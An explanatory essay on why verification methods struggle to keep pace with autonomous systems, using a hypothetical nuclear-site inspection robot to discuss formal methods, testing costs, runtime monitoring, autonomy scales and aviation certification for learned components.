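# Why few verification methods keep up with increasingly autonomous systems

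## Verification, autonomy and two ways of building a decision-maker

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them with little or no human intervention, in surroundings that its designers cannot fully know in advance. Driverless cars are the most familiar example, but planetary rovers, drones that survey mines and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer also qualify to varying degrees. Verification means establishing, by proof, analysis or testing, whether a system meets its stated requirements. Industry routinely verifies ordinary hardware and software, but autonomous systems are harder to verify with the usual methods. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) say this is partly because such systems meet too many different situations for anyone to test them all.

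Inspection robots are a useful example because operators already want them in places where people should not go. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) worked with a commercial four-wheeled robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, on routine inspections of the kind a UK nuclear site needs, and tested their software in simulation and in a laboratory. A simplified, hypothetical version of that robot travels at 2 metres per second, a very brisk walking pace, through a store of waste barrels where people sometimes work. A neural network detects people in the camera images. A rule-based planner uses those detections, a map and a list of barrels still to inspect to decide where to go. A motor controller turns the route into wheel speeds. The main requirement is that the robot does not drive into anyone.

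### Verification, validation and the main methods

The glossary of the US standards agency NIST defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements are the right ones for the intended use. NIST takes both definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000:2015, and they differ only in that the one for validation ends with the requirements for a specific intended use. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's version, in which verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?"

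A safety rule from the nuclear work shows how a system can pass verification but fail validation. Benjumea and colleagues required their robot to stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, and they verified that the decision-making code does so. That distance may be enough for a slow robot, but a robot moving at 2 metres per second covers it in a fortieth of a second. To stop in that space, it would have to brake at about 40 metres per second squared, four times the acceleration of gravity. With brakes that manage 2 metres per second squared, it would need a metre. Such a robot would hit a person in its path even if its code were proven to follow the 5-centimetre rule. Catching this problem requires validation, or verification against a better requirement.

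Requirements also have to be written as precise specifications before anyone can check them. "Do not drive into anyone" is too vague, because it leaves open how much clearance is enough and whether the robot is at fault when someone steps out from behind a barrel half a metre ahead.

The most direct way to check a specification is to test the real system by running it and watching what it does. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 statement of the limit of testing: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Tests with a physical robot are also slow to set up and can endanger the testers, so engineers do much of the work in simulation, where a computer model stands in for the robot and its surroundings. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which even a low-fidelity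 simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test.

Formal verification replaces samples with mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis, and it comes in two main forms:

- **Model checking** is an automatic search through every reachable state of a model for a violation of the specification. Its weakness is that states multiply. Each extra yes-or-no fact in a planner's memory can double their number, so 20 such facts allow about a million states and 40 allow about a trillion.
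- **Theorem proving** derives the property by logical steps from a description of the system, usually with software doing much of the routine work. It can handle infinitely many states, which matters for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, but it asks more of its users.

Luckcuck describes one use of theorem proving, in which Mitsch and colleagues proved that a ground rover keeps its distance from stationary and moving obstacles. The software carried out 85% of the proof steps automatically. But model checking is far more common in robotics. Azaiez and colleagues found that, of 181 papers on formal methods for autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving.

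Model checking usually searches every state of a model of the system rather than the system itself, though some tools do work directly on the program code. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016) describes the resulting tradeoff. A model checker can cover the whole state space of a formal model, while simulation only samples the states of a simulated one. Physical experiments use the actual robot, but cost and safety often limit them to a few runs. None of these methods exhaustively tests the real robot, which is a good reason to combine them.

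Runtime monitoring checks a system while it is in use. A runtime monitor is a program that compares the system's behaviour with a specification and, when the two diverge, records the failure, alerts someone or triggers a response. It can catch cases where the designers' model of the world was wrong, but on its own it only detects them. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can flag the change, but something else has to decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether, and engineers then have to verify that decision too.

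### Automation, autonomy and how much of it

Leahy and colleagues list three features of autonomy on which there is some consensus: the system makes its own decisions to reach a goal, humans intervene little, and the environment is complex and unpredictable. They class an assembly-line robot as automated rather than autonomous, even if it works for months without anyone touching it, because its owners control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict all of its behaviour, including its decisions. The distinction depends little on intelligence, so even a fairly simple machine can be autonomous if it works in a complex, unpredictable environment.

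Other definitions leave out the system's surroundings. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that can make its own decisions and act on them without external supervision and control. Read literally, this might include the assembly robot. The stricter definition is more useful for verification, because predictable surroundings make it feasible to check a system case by case. The barrel store is not predictable in this way. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot in such a store that detects liquid creeping towards it from one of the barrels. The liquid may be a dangerous leak or spilled water, and the robot may not have a sensor that can tell the difference. If a person appears, it could be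 a colleague or an intruder. Nobody can specify the right response to every such situation beforehand.

Autonomy also comes in degrees, and here two quantities are easy to confuse. The *level* of autonomy concerns how little human intervention a system needs. The *scope* concerns how many functions it performs autonomously. For the level, Fisher and colleagues' 2020 paper uses a seven-step scale, adapted from the six grades that the engineering body SAE International defines for road vehicles:

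| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing on its own | Carries out all tasks |
| Low | Completes straightforward but non-trivial tasks alone | Does not stand by to take over |
| Assistance | Helps the operator | Keeps some control, or stays ready to take it back at any time |
| Partial | Takes full control | Watches, and stands ready to intervene immediately |
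| Conditional | Takes full control during specified tasks | May look away, but must intervene on request |
| High | Performs all planned functions under certain circumstances, such as within a set area | May leave the system alone |
| Full | Performs all intended tasks | Never needs to intervene |

The "certain circumstances" in the row for high autonomy correspond to what the car industry calls an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as on particular roads or only in daylight. The row for low autonomy is near the bottom of the scale even though no human stands by, apparently because the tasks are so simple, so the scale partly reflects scope as well as level of autonomy.

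To illustrate scope, Fisher and colleagues compare two vacuum cleaners. Both can cross a room and avoid obstacles, but one can also schedule its cleaning to avoid disturbing the household, so it has greater scope. Level and scope often trade off against each other, because new functions may include some that the system cannot perform alone. The inspection robot might drive a fixed loop with nobody watching, but if it also has to judge whether a puddle is a leak, an operator may have to watch it again.

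Newer scales make the confusion worse, because they use the word "level" for both quantities. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades software agents by the role left to the user. At its fourth level the user is an approver, whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. At the fifth the user is an observer, who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. In *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, Grid Robotics (2026) instead grades the work that people might delegate to a robot. Its four levels are a single action, a task, a workflow and a standing role, such as looking after a family's breakfast. These levels are much closer to scope. "Level 4" therefore means different things on the two scales, so Luckcuck's advice to say which scale one is using seems sound.

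### Rules and weights

Engineers can build the decision-making part of a system in two broad ways. A symbolic system consists of explicit rules, goals or logical statements that a person can read. For example, the inspection robot's planner might have a rule to take aisle 3 if the goal is to photograph barrel 12 and no report places a person in that aisle. Many symbolic decision-makers in robotics follow the belief-desire-intention model, which keeps separate records of the system's information about the world, its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. Someone who wants to know why the robot took aisle 3 can look up the rule and the information that triggered it.

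A sub-symbolic system, or learned system, is trained on data. Training adjusts numerical weights until the system's outputs fit the examples, and those weights then determine its behaviour. A modern neural network can have millions of weights or far more, and a reader usually can't learn anything from a single one.

Each approach is good at what the other does badly. Rules suit decisions whose grounds people can state, such as keeping out of a closed area. Luckcuck mentions that researchers checked an uncrewed aircraft's autonomous pilot against the UK's Rules of the Air, which were already written down for human pilots. But for some problems nobody knows how to write the rules, such as recognising a person in overalls who is half hidden by a barrel in poor light. A network can learn to do this from labelled images. Learned models are opaque, though, and often do worse in surroundings that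 differ markedly from their training data.

In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice as a compromise between symbolic approaches, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned ones, which typically scale better. There are exceptions, since a rulebook can be too large for a model checker to handle and a network can be small enough to verify by proof. They add that neuro-symbolic systems, which combine learned components with explicit reasoning, try to offer the advantages of both but still have reliability problems of their own.

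Most systems contain some of each. Luckcuck expects a typical autonomous system to need both, for example symbolic planning alongside learned vision. An inspection rover in *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) divides the work among several components. One detects obstacles and another finds unusually hot spots worth inspecting. One reasoning agent picks the next goal, a planner computes routes, and a second agent selects the shortest. Researchers have applied formal methods unevenly to these parts. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, only 31 applied them to at least one learned component, although the number has been rising since 2018.

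In 2021 Luckcuck recommended using symbolic methods for high-level decisions and confining learned components to the jobs that need them. Five years later, many roboticists are moving the other way. Grid Robotics reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models working with suitable supporting software matched or beat specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks. In the design it proposes, such a model interprets the request, chooses which skills to call and checks the results. This is the physical version of a language-model agent, a system in which a large language model chooses a sequence of actions. Separate software still keeps the robot stable and can halt it without waiting for the model, but the planner is no longer a set of rules that a person can read.

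The inspection robot keeps the older arrangement, with a learned component for seeing and a symbolic one for deciding. Its motor controller is a feedback loop, neither learned nor symbolic, that engineers describe with differential equations. Control theory has long supplied proofs about such loops, although Fisher and colleagues point out that these proofs rely on models of the environment, and nobody knows exactly how accurate those models are.

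Any of the three parts can break the main requirement. The network may miss a person, the planner may lack a rule for the situation, or the controller may brake too late. An operator watching the screen has some chance of noticing in time and pressing stop. Once the operator leaves, assurance has to come from the evidence gathered beforehand and the robot's own safeguards. Which methods can show that such a robot meets its requirement, and what happens to them as its operators step back?

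## What makes a verification method viable, and how many there are

Dozens of techniques can produce some evidence about the inspection robot. Far fewer can produce enough for its owner to switch it on and walk away. A verification method is viable for a particular component if it passes five tests:

- Someone can write the requirement as a specification precise enough to check.
- People have good reason to trust the result.
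- The method scales to the real component rather than a cut-down version of it.
- The cost in time, money and expertise is bearable.
- A certifier, or whoever else decides whether the system may operate, accepts the evidence.

The same method can pass for one part of the robot and fail for another.

### From a specification to a bearable cost

Verification needs a specification, and the robot's planner is easier to specify than its person detector. An engineer might require that the planner never send the robot into an aisle while its records show a person there. Every term in that requirement matches something in the planner's memory, so a model checker can search for a violation. The equivalent requirement for the detector is that it report a person whenever an image contains one. Nobody can define that in terms of pixels, so engineers check more precise substitutes, such as the miss rate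 on labelled images or whether small changes in brightness ever change the detector's output. A detector could do well on both and still miss someone kneeling behind a barrel.

Occasionally a neural network does come with a full specification. ACAS X, a system that advises pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions, relies on precalculated data that are hard to fit on certified avionics hardware. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, describe attempts to shrink the data by using neural networks to reproduce them. The original data serve as the specification, so engineers can compare a network's output with them. Such comparisons show that networks on their own do not reproduce the data without loss.

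A verification method is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. Model checking and theorem proving are sound as long as the tools work correctly, but testing is not. Even a sound result can mislead if the model differs from the real system. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for removing debris from orbit. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements, such as choosing the best grasping point and avoiding collisions, and checked the system with static proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical testbed. Some requirements looked satisfied in simulation until tests on the physical testbed showed the limits of the real hardware.

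Scaling is a particular problem for model checking because the number of possible states can double with each yes-or-no fact in a system's memory. A tool that examined a million states a second would need about a second for a planner with 20 such facts, 13 days for 40 and roughly 36,000 years for 60. Real tools are often faster because they use compact representations that handle many states at once, but engineers still usually have to simplify the model. Each simplification speeds up the search but makes it less certain that the result applies to the real planner.

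Even a method as simple as testing can take prohibitively long. Suppose the owner of the barrel store wants 95% confidence that the detector misses a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a miss would be 0.9999^*n*, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So the detector needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of testing. One miss raises the required total to about 47,000 encounters. Retraining the network arguably resets the count to zero, because the new weights amount to a new detector.

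Simulated encounters would be far cheaper, but much of the saving would come from using tests whose results are harder to trust. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) note in *Before Autonomy Takes Control* that real physics, sensor errors and changing surroundings are hard to reproduce in robot simulators.

### What an aviation certifier asks for

Even a good verification result is of limited use to an operator if the regulator won't accept it. Aviation is a good example, because its certification process is among the strictest in any industry and developed around software that people write by hand.

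Developers of airborne software usually get it approved by following a standard called DO-178C. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have, and this sets a level from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Higher levels require more evidence.

Much of that evidence relies on traceable requirements. Engineers link each high-level requirement to more detailed ones, and link those to specific pieces of source code. Reviewers can also trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements rather than from the code.

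Structural coverage is a check on those tests. Engineers run them and measure how much of the code they exercised. At level C, the tests have to execute every statement. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision, and at level A the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the robot has to stop if the detector reports a person and the distance is under 5 metres, or if the operator has pressed the stop button. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough for level A:

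| Person reported | Under 5 metres | Button pressed | Robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in whether the detector reports a person, so they show that this condition matters. The first and third rows do the same for distance, and the bottom two for the button. If some code never runs during the tests, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code may not belong there.

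Full code coverage is easy to reach for a neural network and shows almost nothing about whether the network works. The code that runs a simple network is a short loop that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. A single photograph of an empty aisle would execute every statement, and almost certainly both outcomes of the decision about negative sums. That could satisfy the coverage rules even at level A, without testing the network on any image of a person. A good detector differs from a useless one in its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure.

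Traceability has the opposite problem, because engineers cannot achieve it when they cannot match each weight in a learned model to the requirement it serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on their planned aviation standard for machine learning, explains that the machine develops the low-level design and people cannot trace it directly to functional needs. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly said that the behaviour of learned systems may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down into more detailed ones, as engineers do for conventional systems.

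Aviation regulators can accept formal proofs in place of some tests under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. They could therefore accept a proof about the robot's planner if the planner were part of an aircraft. Deciding what to prove about the detector is a harder problem.

### The replacement rules in 2026

EASA's alternative for learned components is *learning assurance*, which takes much of its evidence from the data and the training process instead of the code. Developers specify an operational design domain for the learned component itself, including the ranges and distributions of its operating conditions. They use this domain to check that their data are complete and representative, and to estimate how well the model will handle inputs it has not seen. For the barrel store, the domain might cover light levels, camera height, clothing and how much of a person a barrel can hide.

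This gives developers a clearer idea of what to show, but Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. When they published in February 2026, aviation still had no certification process for AI-based systems.

The guidance has since expanded, though mostly in draft. EASA classifies AI applications by their relationship to the people who use them. At Level 1 the AI assists people. At Level 2 it cooperates with them and can act automatically under their oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A concept paper from March 2024 covered Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue that added Level 3, symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agency took comments until 12 August.

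Formal rules are also unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them, but not yet the most autonomous ones. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, but had not released it when Ryan wrote.

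The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, a gap analysis titled SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains how and why engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee then began drafting a new standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

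The August 2025 draft suggests that the first issue will also be narrow. It covers only models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged in use, and only functions up to level C. Functions whose failure could kill someone normally rank above level C, so if the barrel robot were an aircraft, its person detector would probably fall outside the standard. The committee describes the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. That seems reasonable, but it leaves developers without a standard for the functions where a failure would do the most harm. Reinforcement learning is left to a later issue, and EUROCAE does not expect to publish even a gap analysis on it until June 2027.

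The draft takes what the committee calls a performance-based approach, in which developers show that a model's errors stay within an accepted threshold. Developers don't have to trace each weight to a requirement, but they depend more on the specification and the test data, since a low error rate is only reassuring if the test images resemble what the camera will capture.

### Counting the methods

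The research literature has visible gaps, as we would expect if most verification methods fall short somewhere, but none of the available reviews counts viable methods directly.

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) provides the main early count of formal methods, covering papers from 2007 to 2018. State-transition models, which describe a system as a set of states and the permitted moves between them, appeared 33 times. Logics for stating properties appeared 32 times, and theorem provers much more rarely. The two large counts are related, because a model checker typically takes a state-transition model and a logical property as its inputs. The survey therefore mostly reflects the use of model checking, which suits decision-making written as explicit rules.

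The survey barely covers learned components, judging by its table of formalisms and case studies. Its definition of an autonomous robotic system allows for them, since it includes any machine that uses AI and has a physical presence in the real world. But none of the first 40 entries in the table, which range from surgical robots to robot football, is about verifying a neural network. Only two of the 40 name a theorem prover. The later survey by Azaiez and colleagues suggests that coverage of learned components has improved, but not enough to change the overall picture.

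Testing has different gaps. Chur and colleagues searched for papers about testing robots by running their software, which excludes formal proof, and got 21,068 hits. They cut these to 198 by reading titles, then abstracts, then full papers, and added 49 by hand for a total of 247. Of these, 43 concern simulation and 13 concern tests in the real world. Only 7 concern integration tests, which check that components work together, and 3 concern unit tests, which check small pieces of code such as individual functions. An integration test might reveal that the barrel robot's detector publishes its results in a format that the planner cannot read.

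The small numbers do not seem to be just a product of the search terms. A further search by hand, especially for topics the first search had missed, still found no robotics papers aimed at load testing, which measures how much work a system can handle before it becomes unresponsive. For example, a robot that easily tracks one person might respond too slowly when ten people walk in.

The exact totals deserve some caution, however. When pairs of authors independently screened 60 papers by title, they agreed on only half of them, which is how often two people tossing coins would agree. They responded by excluding only the obvious misfits at that stage, and agreement rose to 71% when they screened abstracts. (The exclusions they list would also leave 192 papers rather than 198, though this makes little difference.)

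Case studies come closer to whole systems. A workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands based its discussions on 11 of them in June 2024, and two years later Farrell and colleagues published tables comparing them. They describe machine learning as "not central" in 8 of the 11. The other three are an underwater vehicle that uses neural networks to interpret sonar, a fire-fighting drone that finds fires with ordinary and thermal cameras, and a nuclear inspection robot, for which they note only that the sector's requirements constrain the use of machine learning. So at most two or three of the systems rely heavily on learned components. The tables list neural network verification only for the underwater vehicle, while 8 of the 11 systems used simulation.

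These figures do not measure *verification coverage*, the share of a system's parts, properties and operating conditions for which some method gives evidence. One paper might describe a tool that thousands of engineers use, while twenty others describe tools that nobody uses outside the laboratory. The three papers on unit testing probably understate how common it is. Chur and colleagues mention that the documentation for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, explains how to write unit tests, and few engineers would publish a paper about following those instructions. Simulation may attract more papers partly because it is still hard to do well. A low count can therefore mean either that researchers have neglected a problem or that engineers have mostly solved it.

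The workshop's figures also have a selection problem. Its organisers run two workshop series, one on formal methods for autonomous systems and one on agents and robots, and researchers in those fields have good reason to pick systems with explicit decision-making. The 8 out of 11 is better evidence of where these researchers can apply their methods than of how common learned components are in robots generally. Farrell and colleagues seem aware of this. They argue that choosing case studies is itself a research challenge, and that researchers should say more clearly which questions they can answer with each one.

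None of these reviews is about language-model agents, which have their own literature and a separate review from 2026.

### Whether methods are really scarce

Verification methods are arguably plentiful. Luckcuck and colleagues' table includes temporal logics, Petri nets, process algebras, hybrid-system provers and runtime monitors. Engineers have applied these methods to satellites, pilotless aircraft, swarms and domestic assistants. Researchers have since built tools that prove properties of trained neural networks, and Chur and colleagues found a couple of hundred papers on testing.

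The objection is right about the number of techniques. But most of them pass some of the five tests for some parts of a system, and few pass all five for a whole one. The workshop's case studies are useful here because Farrell and colleagues list the problems that remain open in each. Matching those problems to the tests takes some judgement, but most have a fairly clear home:

| Case study | Methods used | What remains open | Test most affected |
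|---|---|---|---|
| Debris-removing arm | Proofs, monitors, simulation, physical tests | Carrying results from simulation over to hardware | Trust |
| Underwater vehicle | Network verification, closed-loop analysis, simulation | Uncertain surroundings that the vehicle only partly observes | Trust |
| Robot that hands table legs to a person | Formal verification, simulation, physical experiments | Going beyond narrowly defined tasks | Scale |
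| Hospital triage assistant | Examinable rules, stakeholder review | Evaluation with real patients, regulatory acceptance | Certifier |
| Fire-fighting drone | Conformance tests, simulation | Assurance of learned sensing, approval to operate | Specification, certifier |
| Nuclear inspection robot | Program model checking, monitors, simulation | Showing acceptable assurance in nuclear settings | Certifier |

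Some of these systems still had a serious gap after a great deal of verification effort. The developers of the debris-removing arm, for example, combined four kinds of evidence. The triage assistant's developers avoided part of the problem by choosing rules from clinicians, so that people could examine its reasoning. A clinician also makes the final decision, but regulatory acceptance remains an open problem. None of the 11 case studies lists cost as an open problem, probably more because of what interests academic researchers than because their methods are cheap.

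Still, expecting one method to pass every test for a whole system may be too strict. For conventional aircraft, engineers use DO-178C for software, another standard for electronic hardware and a third for developing the system as a whole, and certifiers accept the combined evidence. A fairer requirement is that every part has at least one viable method and that the results can be combined to cover the whole system.

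The barrel robot comes closer to meeting this standard but still fails. A model checker could probably handle its planner if the rulebook is small enough, and control theory can supply proofs about its motor controller. But the detector's specification is doubtful, testing it is expensive and, judging by aviation, certifiers have no settled rules for accepting the results. The planner also depends on the detector, so a proof that the robot never enters an aisle where its records place a person is of little help when the detector has missed that person.

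## Why verification gets harder as a system takes over more decisions

An operator who watches the barrel robot on a screen makes up for many gaps in its software. If the robot meets a puddle that its rules don't cover, the operator decides what to do. Once the operator leaves, the software has to make that decision, and someone has to specify and verify it. Five things make this hard:

1. Nobody wrote down most of what the operator knew, so the software that takes over has no full specification.
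2. The surroundings contain conditions that nobody modelled.
3. The robot has to handle its own failures correctly.
4. A system that learns or receives updates can outlive the evidence about it.
5. Legal and social duties that used to rest on the operator become requirements on the robot's behaviour.

Each of these problems has at least a partial answer.

### What the operator knew

Requirements for conventional systems tend to say little about the people who run them. Fisher and colleagues point out that they assume a trained pilot or driver will behave professionally, without ever spelling out what that means. When software takes over the pilot's work, it inherits the gap. They suggest starting from the way authorities license people, and working out how to check each quality in software:

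| What a pilot's licence may cover | How to check it in software |
|---|---|
| Physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed to land | Simulation, including tests of the separate sub-skills |
| Knowledge of flying, such as how to read notices about new hazards | Scenarios that require the software to use the knowledge, or formal verification |
| Knowledge of the rules, such as limits on entering some airspace | The same |
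| Priorities, such as breaching a boundary around empty land rather than crashing into a populated area | Formal verification if the priorities are explicit, otherwise scenarios |

Some tests designed for people don't work for programs. A written exam works for people because they can't memorise everything and so have to reason. A program could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them.

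The bigger problem is the abilities that examiners never test because every candidate has them. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, so no rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft still has both. An autopilot can only respond properly if its designers thought of this fault and made sure that later decisions don't rely on the missing wing. Fisher and colleagues cite a real case in which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely.

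If a specification leaves out a requirement, a system can also satisfy the written ones in a useless way. An air traffic control program could prevent conflicts between aircraft by grounding them all, so its specification has to state how much traffic it must handle.

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. Reactions are fast feedback loops, like those of a basic autopilot. Rules state the required behaviour explicitly, as the rules of the air do. Principles guide the system when no rule fits or when following a rule would do harm. Pilots call the human version airmanship. The specification usually becomes less detailed from reactions to rules to principles.

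The barrel robot's motor controller belongs to the reactions layer, and the ban on entering closed aisles is a rule. Suppose a fire alarm sounds while the robot is blocking someone's way out, and it can only move into a closed aisle. A sensible operator would break the rule, but the robot will do so only if its designers have stated which principle outranks the rule, and when.

Researchers have used model checking widely at the rules layer, and some have applied it to explicit ethical priorities. Such a check can show that a robot ranks its principles as its designers intended, but determining whether they chose the right principles requires validation.

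People can fly or drive after a limited set of tests because examiners can take for granted much that people share, such as wanting to survive. Examiners can't assume this of a program, which is a reason to demand a full specification of software even though nobody has one for people. Some requirements for people don't apply to software, though. Fisher and colleagues note that certifiers shouldn't need to worry about software being aggressive, impulsive or sensitive to criticism of its flying. That is probably truer of a rule-based autopilot than of a language model trained on human writing.

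### Surroundings that nobody modelled

Engineers usually assess safety by listing the hazards and dealing with each one. According to Fisher and colleagues, this approach often assumes that the list is finite, that engineers can write it beforehand, and that it stays the same for the life of the system. These assumptions might nearly hold in a barrel store with fixed shelving and trained staff, but they don't hold on an ordinary street.

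Leahy and colleagues describe three ways a system can meet conditions its designers did not plan for. Someone may deploy it somewhere new, the place may change, or the system may itself change the place. For instance, staff who learn that the barrel robot always stops may start stepping in front of it, so it has more close encounters than anyone measured before it arrived.

Even when engineers model a condition, the model has errors of unknown size. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, 2021) warns that small errors can have huge effects in complex feedback control, such as deep reinforcement learning. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) calls an exhaustive risk analysis at the design stage unrealistic, and says better sensors would reduce the uncertainty but could not remove it.

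Sometimes, however, a proof needs only a worst-case assumption about the surroundings, not a detailed model. Suppose the barrel robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the only assumption about people is that they move no faster than 2 metres per second. The robot takes 1 second and 1 metre to stop, and in that second a person could come 2 metres closer. If it starts braking when someone is 3 metres away, it will have stopped by the time they can reach it (ignoring any delay before the brakes act). This holds for anyone within that speed limit, whoever they are and whichever direction they move.

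The remaining assumptions are simpler, but they can still be false: the detector sees the person, nobody runs, and the floor is dry enough. If spilled liquid halves the braking force, stopping takes 2 seconds and 2 metres. A person could cover 4 metres in that time, so the robot needs 6 metres of clearance instead of 3. A robot designed to always allow for a wet floor may spend much of the day standing still.

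### Failures with nobody standing by

A system supervised by a human can often hand over control when it detects a fault. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues could still describe self-driving cars as passing responsibility to a human when something failed in a dangerous situation. A car with nobody in the driver's seat can't do that, and neither can a barrel robot working alone at night.

The robot then has to detect the fault, identify its cause and choose a response, and engineers have to verify each step. The number of cases grows quickly. A robot with 10 components has 10 possible single failures and 45 possible pairs of failures, and the right response to a dead camera may be wrong if the brakes have also failed. Leahy and colleagues say there is less work on how a system should behave when it can no longer do what its designers wanted.

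In one case study, Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. Its developers concentrated on a single response, retracing its path and landing safely. Even for this, they had to consider collisions with people and equipment and, at worst, a fire or explosion. They tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulated mine, but still need stronger evidence that it would cope with harsh conditions underground.

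Removing the operator also removes some ways to fail. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) warns that coordination between a system and its operator can cause safety-critical failures. An operator who has watched a robot work without fault for six hours may not be much of a safeguard anyway. The response to a fault can also be far simpler than the task it interrupts, and engineers often assign it to a separate backup controller. Stopping is a natural response for the barrel robot but a worse one for a car in fast traffic, and a drone in mid-air needs somewhere to land.

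### Evidence that goes out of date

Topcu and colleagues describe assurance as "not once and for all", because an argument that a system is safe is useful only for the surroundings, faults and threats considered when it was made. A new lighting system in the barrel store could weaken months of evidence about the person detector, even if nobody changed the robot.

The robot may also change. Some systems keep learning in use and may acquire behaviour that nobody has tested. Others change whenever the developer sends an update. Sifakis and Harel point out that makers of autonomous vehicles can modify critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice.

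In July 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo was testing its sixth-generation driving system on a new car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It was also preparing to expand its driverless operations to Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Its published safety data come from cities that, as Waymo acknowledges, get no appreciable snow, so they are weak evidence of how safely its cars would drive in a Denver winter.

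Leahy and colleagues would like a system to assess how far a change has weakened its verification and to warn its users. More ambitiously, it might run new tests or simulations on itself, though they note that someone would then have to verify the component that runs them.

A more modest approach is to freeze the software between releases and recheck only what changed. This works best for software built on explicit rules. A theorem prover can replay an old proof after a change, and in some cases people have to step in only where the proof needs small repairs. But retraining a neural network may change every weight, so there is often no small part to recheck.

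### Duties that become behaviour

Computer systems have always had to comply with the law, but designers traditionally handled this in advance and left it out of verification. Leahy and colleagues argue that this stops working when a system makes its own decisions, because whether it meets legal, ethical and social requirements then depends on what it decides in each situation. Topcu and colleagues go further and call a software flaw in such a system "a potential violation of law and morality".

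Healthcare shows how different these duties are from ordinary technical requirements. Leahy and colleagues separate the question of whether a patient needs help from the later questions of which treatment is best, how to explain it, whether to encourage the patient to take part, and who else to involve. Engineers could compare a system's diagnoses with those of doctors, but it is much less clear what standard they could use to judge how it encourages patients.

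Rules that are clear to people are rarely in a form that a tool can check. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues saw no hope of existing algorithms turning the standards of the time into clean formal specifications. One tool, ARSENAL, could produce a full formal model from text but struggled with different ways of expressing negation. Translation tools have presumably improved since then, but even a better tool can't determine what a rule leaves unspecified.

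In one respect, machines may be easier to hold to these duties than people are. Certifiers sometimes need to know both what a system did and why. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit on record, or because it concluded that speeding briefly was the only way to avoid a crash. A human driver's explanation for speeding may be mistaken or self-serving. A symbolic decision-maker has explicit beliefs and goals, so engineers can check its reasons, even for situations that haven't happened yet. Fisher even says that engineers can be certain about decision-making they have formally verified in this way. This advantage holds only when the decisions are explicit and the beliefs behind them are true.

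### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

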